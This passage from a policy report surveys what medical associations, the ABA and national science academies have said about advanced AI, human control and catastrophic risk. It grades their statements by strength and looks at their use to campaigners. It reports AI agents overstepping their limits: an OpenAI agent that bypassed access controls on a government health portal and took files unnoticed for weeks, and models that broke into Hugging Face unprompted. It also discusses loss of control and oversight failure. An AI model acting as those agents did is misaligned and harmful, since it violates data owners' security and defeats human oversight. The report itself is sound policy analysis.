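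The policy mainly protects doctors. An injured patient could still sue the vendor of a faulty product, and might find that easier than suing a physician who could not see how the software worked. But a patient whose doctor had ignored a correct warning might be worse off. Much depends on whether the eventual laws leave ordinary negligence claims intact.

Liability can slow companies down because a firm that has to pay for damage has a reason to test for longer. But the American Medical Association's (AMA) liability policy covers defective clinical products, so it would presumably apply to OpenAI or Anthropic only when somebody sold their models for clinical use. The policy is level 2, as is the AMA's request for risk-based oversight of generative AI in medicine by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices.

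### Doctors writing for themselves

Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues made the call for a moratorium in *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence*, a 2023 article in BMJ Global Health. Two of the five authors held senior posts in International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. The publisher labelled the article analysis and opinion.

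The authors describe three routes by which AI could harm health on a large scale, which BMJ Group's *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D* summarises:

- **Control and manipulation of people.** Governments and companies can analyse huge amounts of personal data to influence voters or watch citizens, and at least 75 countries besides China were expanding AI surveillance. Deepfakes could add to this by causing a general breakdown in trust, with social conflict and damage to public health as a result.
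- **Autonomous weapons.** Cheap drones that select and attack people without human supervision could kill "at an industrial scale".
- **Unemployment.** Estimates of the jobs at risk ran from tens to hundreds of millions over the coming decade, and there is strong evidence that unemployment goes with worse health.

They treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), a theoretical system that could learn and perform the full range of human tasks, as a separate and larger danger. If such a system could improve itself, people might create machines far more intelligent and powerful than humans, and those machines could harm or subjugate humans, deliberately or not.

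The Irish Times' *AI poses risk to health of millions and could cause social division* reports a call for effective regulation of the development and use of AI, and for "a moratorium on the development of self-improving artificial general intelligence" until governments have introduced that regulation. The moratorium request is level 5, and is narrower than the publisher's headline, which announced a call for a halt to AI research and development in general.

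The three routes to harm do little to support the moratorium. Governments can build surveillance systems and autonomous weapons without AGI, and companies can cut jobs without it, so halting self-improving systems would leave most of those harms in place. The case for the moratorium depends on the separate argument about losing control of more intelligent machines, the subject on which doctors have the least expertise. The paper appeals to the precautionary principle, the idea that serious harm can justify action before the evidence is complete.

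The condition for ending the moratorium is also fairly weak. A government could pass a modest law and declare that effective regulation was in place, whereas FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence would keep its prohibition until scientists broadly agreed that development could be safe. But self-improving AI was a good choice of target. It was mostly a theoretical worry in 2023, and three years later the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* were worried about automated AI research, which is close to the same thing.

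#### The response to the article

David McCoy, a co-author, argued at the time that clinicians could not deal with the matter as individuals because it was "a collective policy and systems issue" (reported in Advisory Board, 2023). That is a good argument for taking it to medical associations. None appears to have adopted the moratorium, though a delegate may well have proposed it, since associations consider many motions and the press rarely reports the ones that fail.

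Other health writers accepted part of the argument. Faerron Guzmán (2024), in *Global health in the age of AI*, wrote that AI's existential risks obliged the global health community to get involved, but proposed collaboration across disciplines, stronger governance and attention to equity. A post on BMJ's medical ethics blog instead prioritised present harms, such as child sexual abuse and the exploitation of workers, and argued that the remedy was to work with affected communities, not "to direct our gaze to the distant future". The post may not have been a reply to the 2023 article, but an association's ethics committee would probably hear the same objection.

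This is a reasonable objection to spending all of an association's time on superintelligence, but a weaker reason to have no policy on it, because an association can hold positions on both. That future also looks less distant after the events of 2026.

Richard Armitage, a British general practitioner, tried to revive the subject in 2025. In *Artificial general intelligence* (2025), written for other GPs, he complained that health professionals had given "almost no regard" to the threat from AGI. A longer version published that September, *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (2025), distinguishes misuse, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, from misalignment, where a system pursues its goals in ways that harm people. Armitage proposed a coalition of health professionals to study these risks and explain them to policymakers, but he did not ask for a moratorium.

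A year later he co-founded Physicians for AI Safety, whose one-sentence statement calls the prevention of severe harm from AI "a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war". The wording closely follows a 2023 open letter by technology leaders and others, with "severe harm" in place of "extinction". The comparison with nuclear war puts the statement at level 3. Armitage told prospective signatories that the statement was brief so that they could sign without endorsing any particular forecast or policy. That should make it easier for an association to adopt than the 2023 moratorium, though an association that adopted it would not be taking a view on the pace of development.

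In *Physicians For AI Safety*, a post on an Iowa political blog, Deaton (2026) reported, apparently by mistake, that six prominent physician organisations had joined this statement. Armitage's letter, which Deaton reprinted, mentions no organisations and invites physicians, residents and medical students to sign. Deaton probably conflated it with a joint text on AI in healthcare, the American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026), which six US bodies, including the AMA and the American Academy of Pediatrics, issued on 1 October 2026, three days before the post.

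At least one public health figure, the epidemiologist Abdul El-Sayed, has explicitly backed a pause in AI development. He did so in September 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026). He was speaking as a candidate for the US Senate in Michigan, not for a medical body. In July he had proposed a federal AI agency modelled on the FDA, but he came to think that this didn't go far enough.

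### Why adopted policy stays with clinical use

In a survey published in March 2026, the AMA (2026) found that 81% of physicians used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023, most often to summarise research or write up patient care. More than three-quarters thought it improved their ability to care for patients. Their worries were also mainly about work, including patient privacy, the doctor-patient relationship, and the loss of skills, which concerned 88%. They ranked clear rules on liability highest among the regulatory actions that would help them trust AI. Eight months later, the AMA's house of delegates adopted its liability policy.

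An association that answers to these members will naturally address their practices first. The AMA designed the survey to study AI in medical practice, and the published findings include nothing on loss of control or the pace of development, so the survey is not evidence that doctors are unconcerned about catastrophic risk.

Medical associations are also defending doctors' place in medicine. Deaton reported that on 29 September 2026 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said AI offered a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". A month earlier, a viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA had predicted that AI alone would probably outperform both physicians and physicians working with AI on the cognitive parts of medicine. Medical ethics researchers, an investor and the chief executive of a health company were among the writers, according to TechTarget's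 *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. In the same week, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework on physicians' responsibilities, which is a level 1 text. The AMA insists doctors remain central to patient care, according to *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026).

This defence makes the usual case for limits harder to adopt. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, says that AI "cannot replace physician judgment". People who fear superintelligence expect AI to surpass humans at most of what Whyte means by judgment. An association that endorsed their argument would seem to concede Kennedy's point. It could avoid this by arguing that AI *should* not replace physicians, however capable it becomes. Much of the adopted policy already takes this approach, since it concerns who should have authority and who should answer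 for mistakes.

Medical associations can also influence clinical policy more easily than AI development. They know the insurers, regulators and state legislators involved, and the Texas law shows that they can get results. They have no similar record with AI developers, and a delegate could reasonably ask why the AMA should try to influence training runs when computing societies have not.

The term "augmented intelligence" narrows the subject further, because it assumes that a clinician is using the AI. In his letter, Armitage cited an incident that the Australian prime minister disclosed on 24 September 2026. An OpenAI agent had bypassed access controls on a government health data portal and taken non-public files, and OpenAI noticed only weeks later. No doctor had chosen to use that agent, so no physician could have reviewed what it did.

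## What have bar associations said about advanced AI?

The ABA has a policy that would cover such an agent, whoever was using it. In February 2023 its house of delegates urged every organisation that develops AI to keep its systems under human control, and urged legislators to follow the same principle in legislation. Of the texts adopted by the large societies, this is probably the easiest to use in arguing for limits on frontier AI. The ABA did not make that argument, and it doesn't appear to have adopted any position on frontier AI or catastrophic risk since. Most of its other work on AI concerns lawyers, courts and deepfakes.

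### The ABA's first AI policies

In 2019 the ABA's House of Delegates adopted Resolution 112, which urged courts and lawyers to address the ethical and legal issues that AI raises, such as bias, unexplained automated decisions and the oversight of AI vendors. The ABA's Section of Science & Technology Law had proposed it, and the delegates added the words "in the practice of law". LawSites, a blog on legal technology, called the resolution "brief and short on details". The added words probably made little difference, since the section's report was mostly about how lawyers use AI. The resolution is level 1 on the position scale.

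Resolution 700, from February 2022, is much firmer. It reaches level 5, but only for pretrial risk assessment tools, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend if granted bail. According to ABA Journal's *ABA House adopts 3 guidelines to improve use of artificial intelligence* (2023), delegates urged governments not to use these tools unless the supporting data is public and has been validated to show that it contains no conscious or unconscious bias.

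A campaigner could borrow the burden of proof in the ABA's Resolution 700. People may normally use software until somebody shows that it does harm, but under the resolution a government should not use a tool until somebody shows that it is fair. FLI's statement on superintelligence has the same structure. The ABA's condition is also very hard to meet, because it is difficult to prove that a data set contains no unconscious bias. But lawyers know criminal courts well, so many delegates could judge these tools from experience, while few could judge a training run that way.

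### Resolution 604 and human control

The policy on human control is the American Bar Association's *Resolution 604* (2023), which the house adopted on 6 February 2023, about six weeks before FLI's pause letter. It has three guidelines:

- Developers should ensure that their AI products, services, systems and capabilities are subject to human authority, oversight and control.
- People and organisations should answer for the consequences of their use of AI, including any injury that the law recognises, unless they took reasonable measures against it.
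- Developers should make their systems transparent and traceable by documenting their key decisions about design, data and risk, while protecting intellectual property.

The ABA's use of "developers" includes companies that integrate, supply or operate AI systems. The ABA also urges Congress, federal agencies, and state legislatures and regulators to follow its guidelines in legislation and standards. Two months later, the IEEE published principles that called for good conduct from developers and operators.

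The ABA's Cybersecurity Legal Task Force submitted the resolution. Four other groups co-sponsored it: the sections on antitrust law, on science and technology law, and on tort, trial and insurance practice, and the Standing Committee on Law and National Security. The task force recorded no minority views. The resolution's text was hardly controversial, since Microsoft and Google had already published similar principles, and the task force quoted both companies in support.

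#### Does "control" cover systems still in development?

The American Bar Association's guidelines address organisations that "design, develop, deploy, and use" AI, with no exception for systems that a company has not released. As worded, the first guideline would therefore cover a model doing automated AI research inside a laboratory, although the rules that the ACM's European committee proposed for agents in operation might not.

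The task force's explanatory report gives this reading less support. The task force wanted developers to build in accountability, transparency and traceability "from the beginning of the development process", but left control out of that list. The report's examples are mostly finished products that make decisions about people, such as programs that screen job applicants, tenants and borrowers. Its most concrete description of control is "human control over the selection of inputs and generation of outputs", which suits a credit-scoring program better than an agent that chooses its own next step. The task force mentioned ChatGPT in a footnote about client confidentiality. It also listed weapons that find and target people without human intervention among "recent AI innovations", without discussing how they fit the first guideline.

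The task force seems to have meant control mainly in the legal sense that some person or company must answer for whatever the system does. Nobody can sue an algorithm, because it lacks the legal status that lets a court hold a person or corporation liable. Lucy Thomson, who introduced the resolution, told delegates that it was "not appropriate to shift legal responsibility to a computer", ABA Journal reported.

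People who worry about superintelligence use "control" in a different sense, to mean that humans can steer a system and stop it. A company may be fully liable for a system and still be unable to stop it.

#### Could it support a limit?

A supporter of limits could still reasonably argue that a bill prohibiting the training of systems that nobody can show to be controllable would be consistent with existing ABA policy. Delegates said that developers should *ensure* human control, and a developer who cannot ensure it for a particular system can comply only by not building that system. Delegates also urged Congress to follow the guideline in legislation.

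An opponent could fairly reply that the ABA attached no consequence to a breach, and that the task force said it wanted to maximise the benefits of AI. Nobody defined control, so a company could claim to have it because an employee can switch off the servers. The second guideline also excuses organisations that took reasonable measures, which implies that some harm will happen and that the law should tolerate it. That rule is sensible for a faulty hiring program but poor for a catastrophe, because nobody could repair the damage afterwards.

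The incident with the agent in the Australian health portal somewhat strengthens the supporter's side. OpenAI would struggle to argue that the agent was subject to human oversight, because the company noticed only weeks later. But one failure of oversight does not prove that control is impossible, and OpenAI could reply that it needs better monitoring rather than a halt.

Resolution 604 is level 2. It gives decent support to a law requiring companies to demonstrate control before they proceed, but quoting it as a call for limits would overstate it. It would be better used as a precedent for a new resolution. The American Bar Association asks sponsors to explain how a proposal relates to existing policy, and a sponsor could combine the human control in Resolution 604 with the burden of proof in Resolution 700.

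The sponsors of Resolution 604 would be natural to approach. The antitrust section could be especially useful, since an agreement between AI companies to slow down might break competition law. The Cybersecurity Legal Task Force may have other priorities now. Its incoming co-chair spoke in September 2026 about protecting clients' data and helping lawyers use AI tools well, according to Law360's *ABA Cyber Task Force Co-Chair Eyes AI Education Boost*.

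The ABA's lobbyists already have permission to use the resolution. The task force planned to send it to members of Congress, state legislators and the executives of AI companies, and encouraged the ABA to cite it in briefs to courts. In ABA Journal's *As AI transforms the landscape, the ABA provides trusted guidance* (2026), the ABA's Governmental Affairs Office described the policy as requiring "meaningful human authority and oversight". That description leaves out "control", the word a campaigner most needs, though the omission is probably shorthand.

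#### Liability for frontier developers

The second guideline would make AI companies liable for some harms, but a footnote may limit that liability. In it, the task force said that the usual rule on component parts would apply. Under that rule, the maker of a sound component is not liable when somebody builds it into a larger product that is defective. A frontier developer that sells access to its model could argue that the model is a component and that the customer is liable. This defence would not help a company whose own agents did the damage, as at Hugging Face. For ordinary commercial harms, though, it could weaken the financial pressure on developers to test for longer.

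### The AI task force

Mary Smith, then president of the American Bar Association (ABA), created a separate Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence in August 2023. In her foreword to its first annual report, *Addressing the Legal Challenges of AI* (2024), she noted that the United States had no comprehensive federal law regulating the development of AI or restricting its use.

The task force concentrated on the legal profession. beSpacific, a legal research blog, lists the task force's main subjects as legal practice, ethical dilemmas, generative AI, access to justice, the courts, legal education, and risk management and governance. Of these, only risk management and governance could obviously include catastrophic risk.

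The second and final report came out in December 2025. According to LawSites' *AI Has Moved from Experiment to Infrastructure for the Legal Profession* (2025), its central conclusion was that AI was becoming core infrastructure for the law and that the profession should move from asking whether to use it to deciding how to govern and supervise it. Law360's *ABA Flags AI Fears* (2025) reported that the main fears included the loss of skills among junior lawyers, deepfakes as evidence in court, and law firms' lack of technical knowledge.

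The report also included guidelines for judges, which *American Bar Association's AI Task Force concludes work with new report* (So, 2025) summarises. Judges were to verify whatever an AI system produced, on the grounds that AI was incapable of reasoning, judgment or discretion. Verification is good advice for a judge tempted to let a chatbot draft a ruling, but the claim about what AI cannot do was already doubtful, and a reader who accepted it would have little reason to fear losing control of such systems.

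So's summary mentions the spread of misinformation and threats to elections but no catastrophic risk. The two annual reports may mention such risk, but it was probably not a main theme. The task force has closed, and the ABA's Center for Innovation has taken over its AI resources.

### Lobbying on deepfakes

The ABA has been more active in Congress on deepfakes than on the development of AI. In 2025 it adopted a policy calling for federal legislation against using AI to copy a person's voice or likeness without permission. It now supports the No Fakes Act, a bill that would make people and companies liable for knowingly distributing such copies. The task force also helped run an AI "crash course" for members of Congress and their staff in 2024 and a webinar on deepfakes for congressional offices in 2025.

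At these events, the ABA's experts also learn which AI issues most worry federal policymakers, and the association uses what they learn when it develops policy, according to ABA Journal. Campaigners who want the ABA to raise frontier AI with Congress may therefore find that it is waiting for Congress to raise the subject first. They could ask sympathetic members of Congress to bring it up at the next briefing.

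### Guidance for lawyers

Bar associations also publish guidance on lawyers' own use of AI, all of it level 1. The ABA's ethics committee issued its first formal opinion on generative AI in July 2024. The committee's opinions are not binding, but courts have treated them as persuasive when interpreting state rules on lawyers' conduct.

The Canadian Bar Association passed the resolution *AI's Impact on the Legal Profession* at its annual meeting in February 2026. The resolution's preamble lists leaks of client information, algorithmic bias, weaker oversight by lawyers, and AI systems that help people practise law without authorisation. Clients have good reason to care about the first three. Objecting to the fourth partly protects lawyers from competition, although bad legal advice from a machine can hurt people.

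In August a committee of the New York City Bar Association called for a national framework on AI within the American Bar Association's model rules of professional conduct. It concluded that AI tools "cannot substitute for professional legal judgment" (Keckley, 2026, *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*). The chief executive of the American Medical Association says much the same about physicians.

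### The 2026 meetings of the house of delegates

Only one of the 32 items before the house on 9 February 2026 names AI. Resolution 508 urges officials at every level of government to prevent and reduce the use of generative AI and deepfakes to abuse students. It does not address frontier AI development.

The American Bar Association's *2026 Midyear Meeting Daily Journal* (2026) records that the house adopted a resolution that day that was unrelated to AI but more encouraging for campaigners. Resolution 402, proposed by the Guam Bar Association, urges the executive branch to stop leasing the seabed off US territories for commercial mining. It also asks that no ocean industrialisation go ahead without the free, prior and informed consent of Indigenous and local communities. The ABA is therefore willing to urge the government to halt an industrial activity until affected people agree, as it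 was willing in 1997 to call for a halt to executions. The resolution also shows that one small bar association can put such a question to nearly 600 delegates. But leasing and territorial consent are clearly legal matters, and the sponsor of a resolution on frontier AI would have to show that it is one too.

Delegates also urged Congress to repeal the law that gives the firearms industry special immunity from lawsuits. If AI companies asked Congress for similar protection, opponents within the ABA could cite that vote. The house also urged all nations, the United Nations and the African Union to hold people accountable for atrocities in Ethiopia, so an international agreement on AI would not be an unusual subject for it.

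The house next met on 3 and 4 August, three weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. It considered dozens of resolutions, including one to prohibit the manufacture, sale and possession of devices that make a semi-automatic firearm fire like a machine gun, according to Sullivan Papain's *Chris DelliCarpini Attends ABA Annual Conference and House of Delegates Meeting*. Other published accounts mention law firm recruitment, client confidentiality, bar exams and support for law schools at historically Black colleges. None of these accounts mentions AI, but they cover only some of the resolutions, so the house may have passed one on AI that the press did not report.

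From 6 November to 4 December the ABA surveyed its members on what it should press for in the new Congress. According to ABA Journal's *Help set the ABA’s new advocacy agenda in D.C* (2026), members first ranked issues that fit existing policy, then answered open questions about other issues, including ones that might need a new policy. Members could have raised frontier AI in response to the open questions. The house of delegates meets again at the ABA's midyear conference in Chicago, which runs from 27 January to 1 February 2027.

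## What have national academies said about advanced AI?

In April 2024 the science academies of the G7 countries told their governments that more capable AI systems would need formal guarantees of safety before deployment. Their statement goes further than the ABA's guideline on human control, which set no condition for release. It also appears to be the strongest text on AI that the US or British academies have adopted, though it does not limit what companies can train. The academies' longer and better-supported work, most of it American, covers specific fields such as biology and cybersecurity. None of it seems to examine how people could lose control of advanced AI, or how fast companies should develop it.

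### The G7 academies

The G7 science academies write joint statements before their governments' yearly summit, and the host country's academy leads the drafting. The Royal Society's *Science academies of the G7 call for urgent action* (2024) lists six statements for the 2024 summit in Italy, on subjects including farming, nuclear arms control and AI.

The G7 science academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2024) makes twelve points. It carries the names of the leaders of eight academies, including the US National Academy of Sciences (NAS) and the Royal Society, the UK's academy of science. It is presented as the position of the academies themselves, not as a paper by some of their members.

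The second point is that "formal safety guarantees will be required before deployment can proceed" as systems become more capable and pose greater risks to human control. In computer science, a formal guarantee usually means a mathematical proof that a program stays within stated bounds. Nobody knows how to produce one for a large language model, so if the academies meant that kind of proof, the condition would keep the most capable systems off the market, perhaps for many years. They may have meant something weaker, since they go on to ask for verification, testing and monitoring, "ideally by independent bodies", which companies could arrange now. "Will be required" could also be a forecast rather than a demand. The statement gives no level of capability at which the requirement would begin.

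If the academies' statement is a demand, it is level 5 on the position scale, for deployment only. The HFES proposal is also level 5 for use, but its condition depends on where people use the AI, such as in a hospital or a power grid. The academies' condition depends on how capable the system is and how well people can control it, which is much closer to what campaigners want. Like the rules the ACM's European committee proposed, it may still miss automated AI research on unreleased models. The academies did not define "deployment", and it is arguable whether such research counts.

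The tenth point is about red lines. The academies wanted society to draw them through regulators and democratic processes, and wanted developers to "take the onus to demonstrate" that their systems do not cross them. Placing the burden of proof on developers matters a good deal when a safety test is inconclusive. The academies did not propose any particular line. They made this point 17 months before the public appeal for an international agreement on red lines.

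Other points would help campaigners less. The academies wanted wider global access to high-performance computing, which could make a limit on large training runs harder to enforce. They said that decisions to allow or restrict the open release of powerful models must be "subject to democratic oversight", but did not say which way those decisions should go. They noted that some people want to ban autonomous weapons and others want to regulate them strictly, but did not take a side. Campaigners against superintelligence may find that discouraging, because the campaign to ban autonomous weapons is much older than theirs.

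The G7 science academies returned to AI in 2025, in a statement that also covered data security. The abstract of *Advanced Technologies and Data Security* (2025) mentions "potentially serious risks", citing an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, and calls for governance that confronts the problems without stifling the benefits. The French Académie des sciences (2025) stressed the urgency of robust, ethical and coordinated governance when it presented the text. The statement is at level 2. Its abstract does not repeat the earlier demand for guarantees before deployment.

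The Royal Society's *G7 science academies release 2026 statements on addressing global challenges* (2026) lists statements on the Arctic, large satellite constellations and brain health. None is mainly about AI, though the brain health statement includes it among the breakthroughs that create "unprecedented opportunities" for brain research, according to the National Academy of Sciences (NAS). The academies published the statements in May, about two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so their choice of subjects is weak evidence of what they think now. If the usual rotation holds, the United States will host the G7 in 2027 and the NAS will lead the drafting.

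### The British academies

Britain's academies had already been more direct about catastrophe. After governments and AI companies met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss the risks of frontier AI, the Academy of Medical Sciences issued *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) with the Royal Society, the British Academy and the Royal Academy of Engineering. The four academies said it was crucial to put in place systems to mitigate both AI's immediate effects on people's lives and "the longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk".

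That is a cautious version of level 3, since the academies refer to concerns about the risk without saying how likely they think it is. No medical association appears to have said as much in formal policy, so the Academy of Medical Sciences, whose fellows are medical researchers, is a useful precedent for campaigners who approach doctors.

The rest of the statement is milder. The academies call longer-term risks important but say that near-term risks "must be addressed", partly because they could "hinder adoption of beneficial new technologies". This concern about slow adoption may make the academies less easy allies for people who want slower development, although it is consistent to want hospitals to adopt today's AI faster and companies to build the next model more slowly. The academies did not ask for a limit, but they promised to champion "comprehensive AI safety standards" and offered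 experts to help new safety bodies watch for future risks.

The Royal Society has also published a level 1 statement about its own work, the *Statement on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. In it, the Society promises to "proactively use AI" where this can strengthen research, speed up discovery and support scientists, while upholding standards of integrity.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national research institute for AI and data science, is not an academy, but it went further in September 2026. Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks* reports that the institute listed the loss of meaningful human control among five priority threats and urged governments to introduce binding rules and set up international regimes for testing and verification. That is close to level 4. The institute also claimed a "broad consensus regarding the realistic possibility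 of catastrophic AI risk", which an academy would be well placed to check.

#### Meetings and individual fellows

Some texts carry the name of an academy or its fellows without stating the academy's position. The Royal Society and the US National Academy of Sciences held a forum on AI in science in London in June 2024. The National Academy of Sciences' summary, *An inflection point for scientific research*, states that the organisers did not design the meeting to produce conclusions or recommendations, and that the views are the speakers' and not necessarily those of either academy. Several speakers worked for Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

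One speaker, the climate scientist Tapio Schneider, described how AI can speed up the cycle of building, testing and revising a scientific model, and said that AI might eventually automate the whole cycle. The National Academies had published a report on automated research in 2022. Automated AI research would apply the same cycle to AI itself, so the academies have already done some relevant work. But the forum mostly treated automation as a way to speed up discoveries in fields such as chemistry and climate science, where a better model does not build its successor.

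In March 2026, The Elders, a group of former national leaders and other public figures, published a declaration that could be mistaken for an academy's view. *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* calls the gap in AI governance a crisis and warns that biological, chemical and nuclear risks "could be catastrophic". The signatories include Stuart Russell and Wendy Hall, both fellows of the Royal Society, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but neither academy signed. It is accurate to say that fellows of the Royal Society support the declaration, though a careless reader might think this means the Society itself does.

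### Studies by the US National Academies

The three US academies run most of their studies together as the National Academies. They published their own account of this work, Kearney (2026), *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*, on 24 September 2026. It lists a 2024 expert group on using AI responsibly in research, two 2025 reports (one on the future of work and one on biotechnology), and a 2026 publication on cybersecurity. Neil Shubin, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, told Kearney that the academies were continually looking for opportunities to explore how to pursue and apply AI safely.

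Kearney's account leaves out the 2024 G7 statement, which the NAS signed under Shubin's predecessor, Marcia McNutt. The omission may mean nothing, since Kearney was mainly listing studies, but it is slightly odd in an article on AI safety because the statement is the academy's strongest on the subject.

#### AI and biology

The biotechnology report, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), is a consensus study. It asks how much AI tools trained on biological data add to the danger that somebody will make a biological weapon. The committee considered three kinds of misuse:

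- **Designing toxins.** Existing tools could do this, but the harm would probably be local.
- **Making an existing pathogen more dangerous.** Tools might predict some features linked to virulence, but they lacked the data to do much more.
- **Designing a new virus.** No tool could do this, and the committee knew of no data set that could train one.

Anyone with a harmful design would also have to produce it in a laboratory, which remained a serious obstacle. The committee held its public meetings between August and October 2024, so these findings are now two years old, in a field the committee called fast-moving.

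Its main recommendation on risk is an "if-then" strategy, in which government agencies would watch for particular data sets and capabilities and take a further step when one appeared. For example, if a model could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate, officials would assess the risk of its use in a weapon. The committee preferred this to restrictions based on predictions of what AI might do later, because it did not want to hinder useful research unnecessarily.

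The strategy resembles the capability thresholds that Amodei proposed in November 2026, but crossing one of the committee's thresholds would lead to risk assessment and mitigation, which would not necessarily include restricting the model. The committee also wanted federal agencies to fund better biological data sets and to develop "frontier AI-enabled biological tools". The report reaches level 3 for one kind of risk, since the committee accepts that a future tool could contribute to a pandemic. It does not reach level 4, because nothing in it aims to slow AI development.

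The report's scope is a larger problem for campaigners. In its introduction, the National Academies committee excludes general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from the study, except as possible assistants for working with biological tools. Most proposed limits would cover these general-purpose systems. Neither campaigners nor opponents of limits can therefore fairly use the report to show whether frontier AI adds to the risk of biological weapons.

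The committee wanted two bodies to develop the strategy. One was the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

#### AI and cybersecurity

*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026) came out on 24 June 2026, less than three weeks before AI models broke into Hugging Face. It predicts that AI will favour attackers at first, because an attacker needs only one way in and AI can reduce the steps needed to find and exploit a flaw. A defender's work is harder to speed up, since it involves checking alerts, coordinating several teams and repairing systems without breaking them. Later, AI might let defenders find and fix flaws continuously,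 with the advantage of seeing their own systems from the inside.

The National Academies' executive summary lists three ways to give defenders the time they need: controlling access to leading models, restricting exports of critical hardware and limiting the distribution of models. According to the summary, none of these measures is likely to last, because advanced AI will spread around the world, partly through models that anyone can download. In the longer term, security will probably depend more on resilient systems than on restricted access, according to the same summary. Paul England told Galvin (2026), in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, that the central task was to "shorten the interval" before defenders gain the advantage.

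*Pacing the Frontier* also discusses buying time before AI improves further, whereas Bliss and her co-authors mostly mean time before existing capabilities reach more people. A company that restricts access to one model can keep training the next, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The argument Bliss and her co-authors make could also support slower development, since defenders would have longer to prepare for each new model. But a slowdown would also delay the better defensive tools they hope for, and they do not work through this trade-off. Their doubts about durability would apply to a purely national limit on development, and somewhat less to an international one.

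They were also asked about AI as a tool for attack, a tool for defence and a target. The models that broke into Hugging Face do not fit easily into any of these roles, since nobody had told them to attack that company. The publication discusses autonomous agents that probe networks for weaknesses, but apparently as weapons that a human attacker launches. An agent that attacks somebody while pursuing a task of its own raises the question of control, which the assignment did not cover.

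The summary also says that generative AI systems "lack clear behavioral guarantees", which may be more useful to campaigners than the passage on buying time. Two years earlier, the G7 academies had said that systems posing greater risks to human control would need formal safety guarantees before deployment. If both statements are right, companies should not yet deploy the systems that pose those risks. No academy seems to have combined the two statements, and they may not mean quite the same thing by guarantees, but this is probably the best case for a limit that anyone can make from academy texts alone.

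The case would rest partly on three people's judgement. According to the front matter, the authors are responsible for the content, and the National Academies' terms ruled out "formal findings, conclusions, recommendations, or policy advice". The remarks on access and exports are therefore not recommended restrictions, and the publication is not placed on the position scale.

### Who sets the question

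The academies' texts differ in who decided what to ask, and this goes some way to explaining how far each one goes.

| Text | Who set the question | Who stands behind the text | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK joint statement, 2023 | The academies | Four academies | 3 |
| G7 statement on AI, 2024 | The academies | Eight academies | 5 for deployment, if it is a demand; no limit on development |
| US study on AI in the life sciences, 2025 | The US government | An expert committee | 3, for biological misuse |
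| G7 statement on advanced technologies, 2025 | The academies | The G7 academies | 2 |
| US consultation on cybersecurity, 2026 | The National Academies, with private money | Three authors | None; it takes no position |

The academies have mentioned existential risk and human control when they chose the subject themselves, but only in short texts that offer almost no evidence. The 2024 G7 statement covers all of AI, from copyright to schools, in about four pages, and does not explain why the academies expect greater risks to human control. The studies do provide evidence, but only on the question the committee was asked to answer.

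A sponsor can considerably narrow the question a study asks, even though it doesn't choose the answer. The life sciences study began with a 2023 executive order, and *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025) names the Department of Defense as the study's sponsor. Government representatives told the committee that they wanted a balanced understanding of benefits and risks. The request was reasonable, and a committee that follows it will naturally recommend ways to promote the technology as well as contain it.

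Nobody seems to have asked the National Academies for a study of loss of control over AI or of the pace of AI development, though one may have started without attracting notice. The AI events on their calendar for autumn 2026 concern particular industries. For example, the programme for *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the Electricity System* (2026), an October workshop, included a session on critical roles for humans and a discussion of whether AI agents could realistically run a power grid on their own.

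In October 2026 the White House's AI task force decided to commission a report on a broader set of risks, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. It chose the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members the president appoints, instead of the National Academies. Congress or a private donor could still ask the National Academies for a separate report. The cybersecurity consultation needed no government sponsor because a family fund paid for it.

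## When have such societies called for a halt before?

In 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked researchers around the world to stop certain experiments with DNA, and they appear to have done so. Since then, lawyers have called for a halt to executions, a computing committee for a halt to some uses of facial recognition, and gene therapy societies for a halt to the creation of gene-edited babies. All four calls are level 5 on the position scale, but only the 1974 call clearly stopped what it was meant to stop. Several professional groups also passed resolutions on nuclear weapons in the 1980s. The main American society of microbiologists, by contrast, has mostly resisted limits on risky research in its own field.

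### Recombinant DNA, 1974

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different sources, such as a virus and a bacterium. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg was working with DNA from a virus that causes tumours. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium widely used in laboratories that also lives in the human gut. Berg paused the work because he could not be certain he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

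Others kept going, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked. Scientists at a conference that year asked the academy to consider the hazards, and its president turned to Berg for advice. By then, researchers were requesting plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy, for the kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up. In Time's *Doomsday*, Berg said he was "really shocked". His committee met in April 1974 and quickly agreed to ask for a halt.

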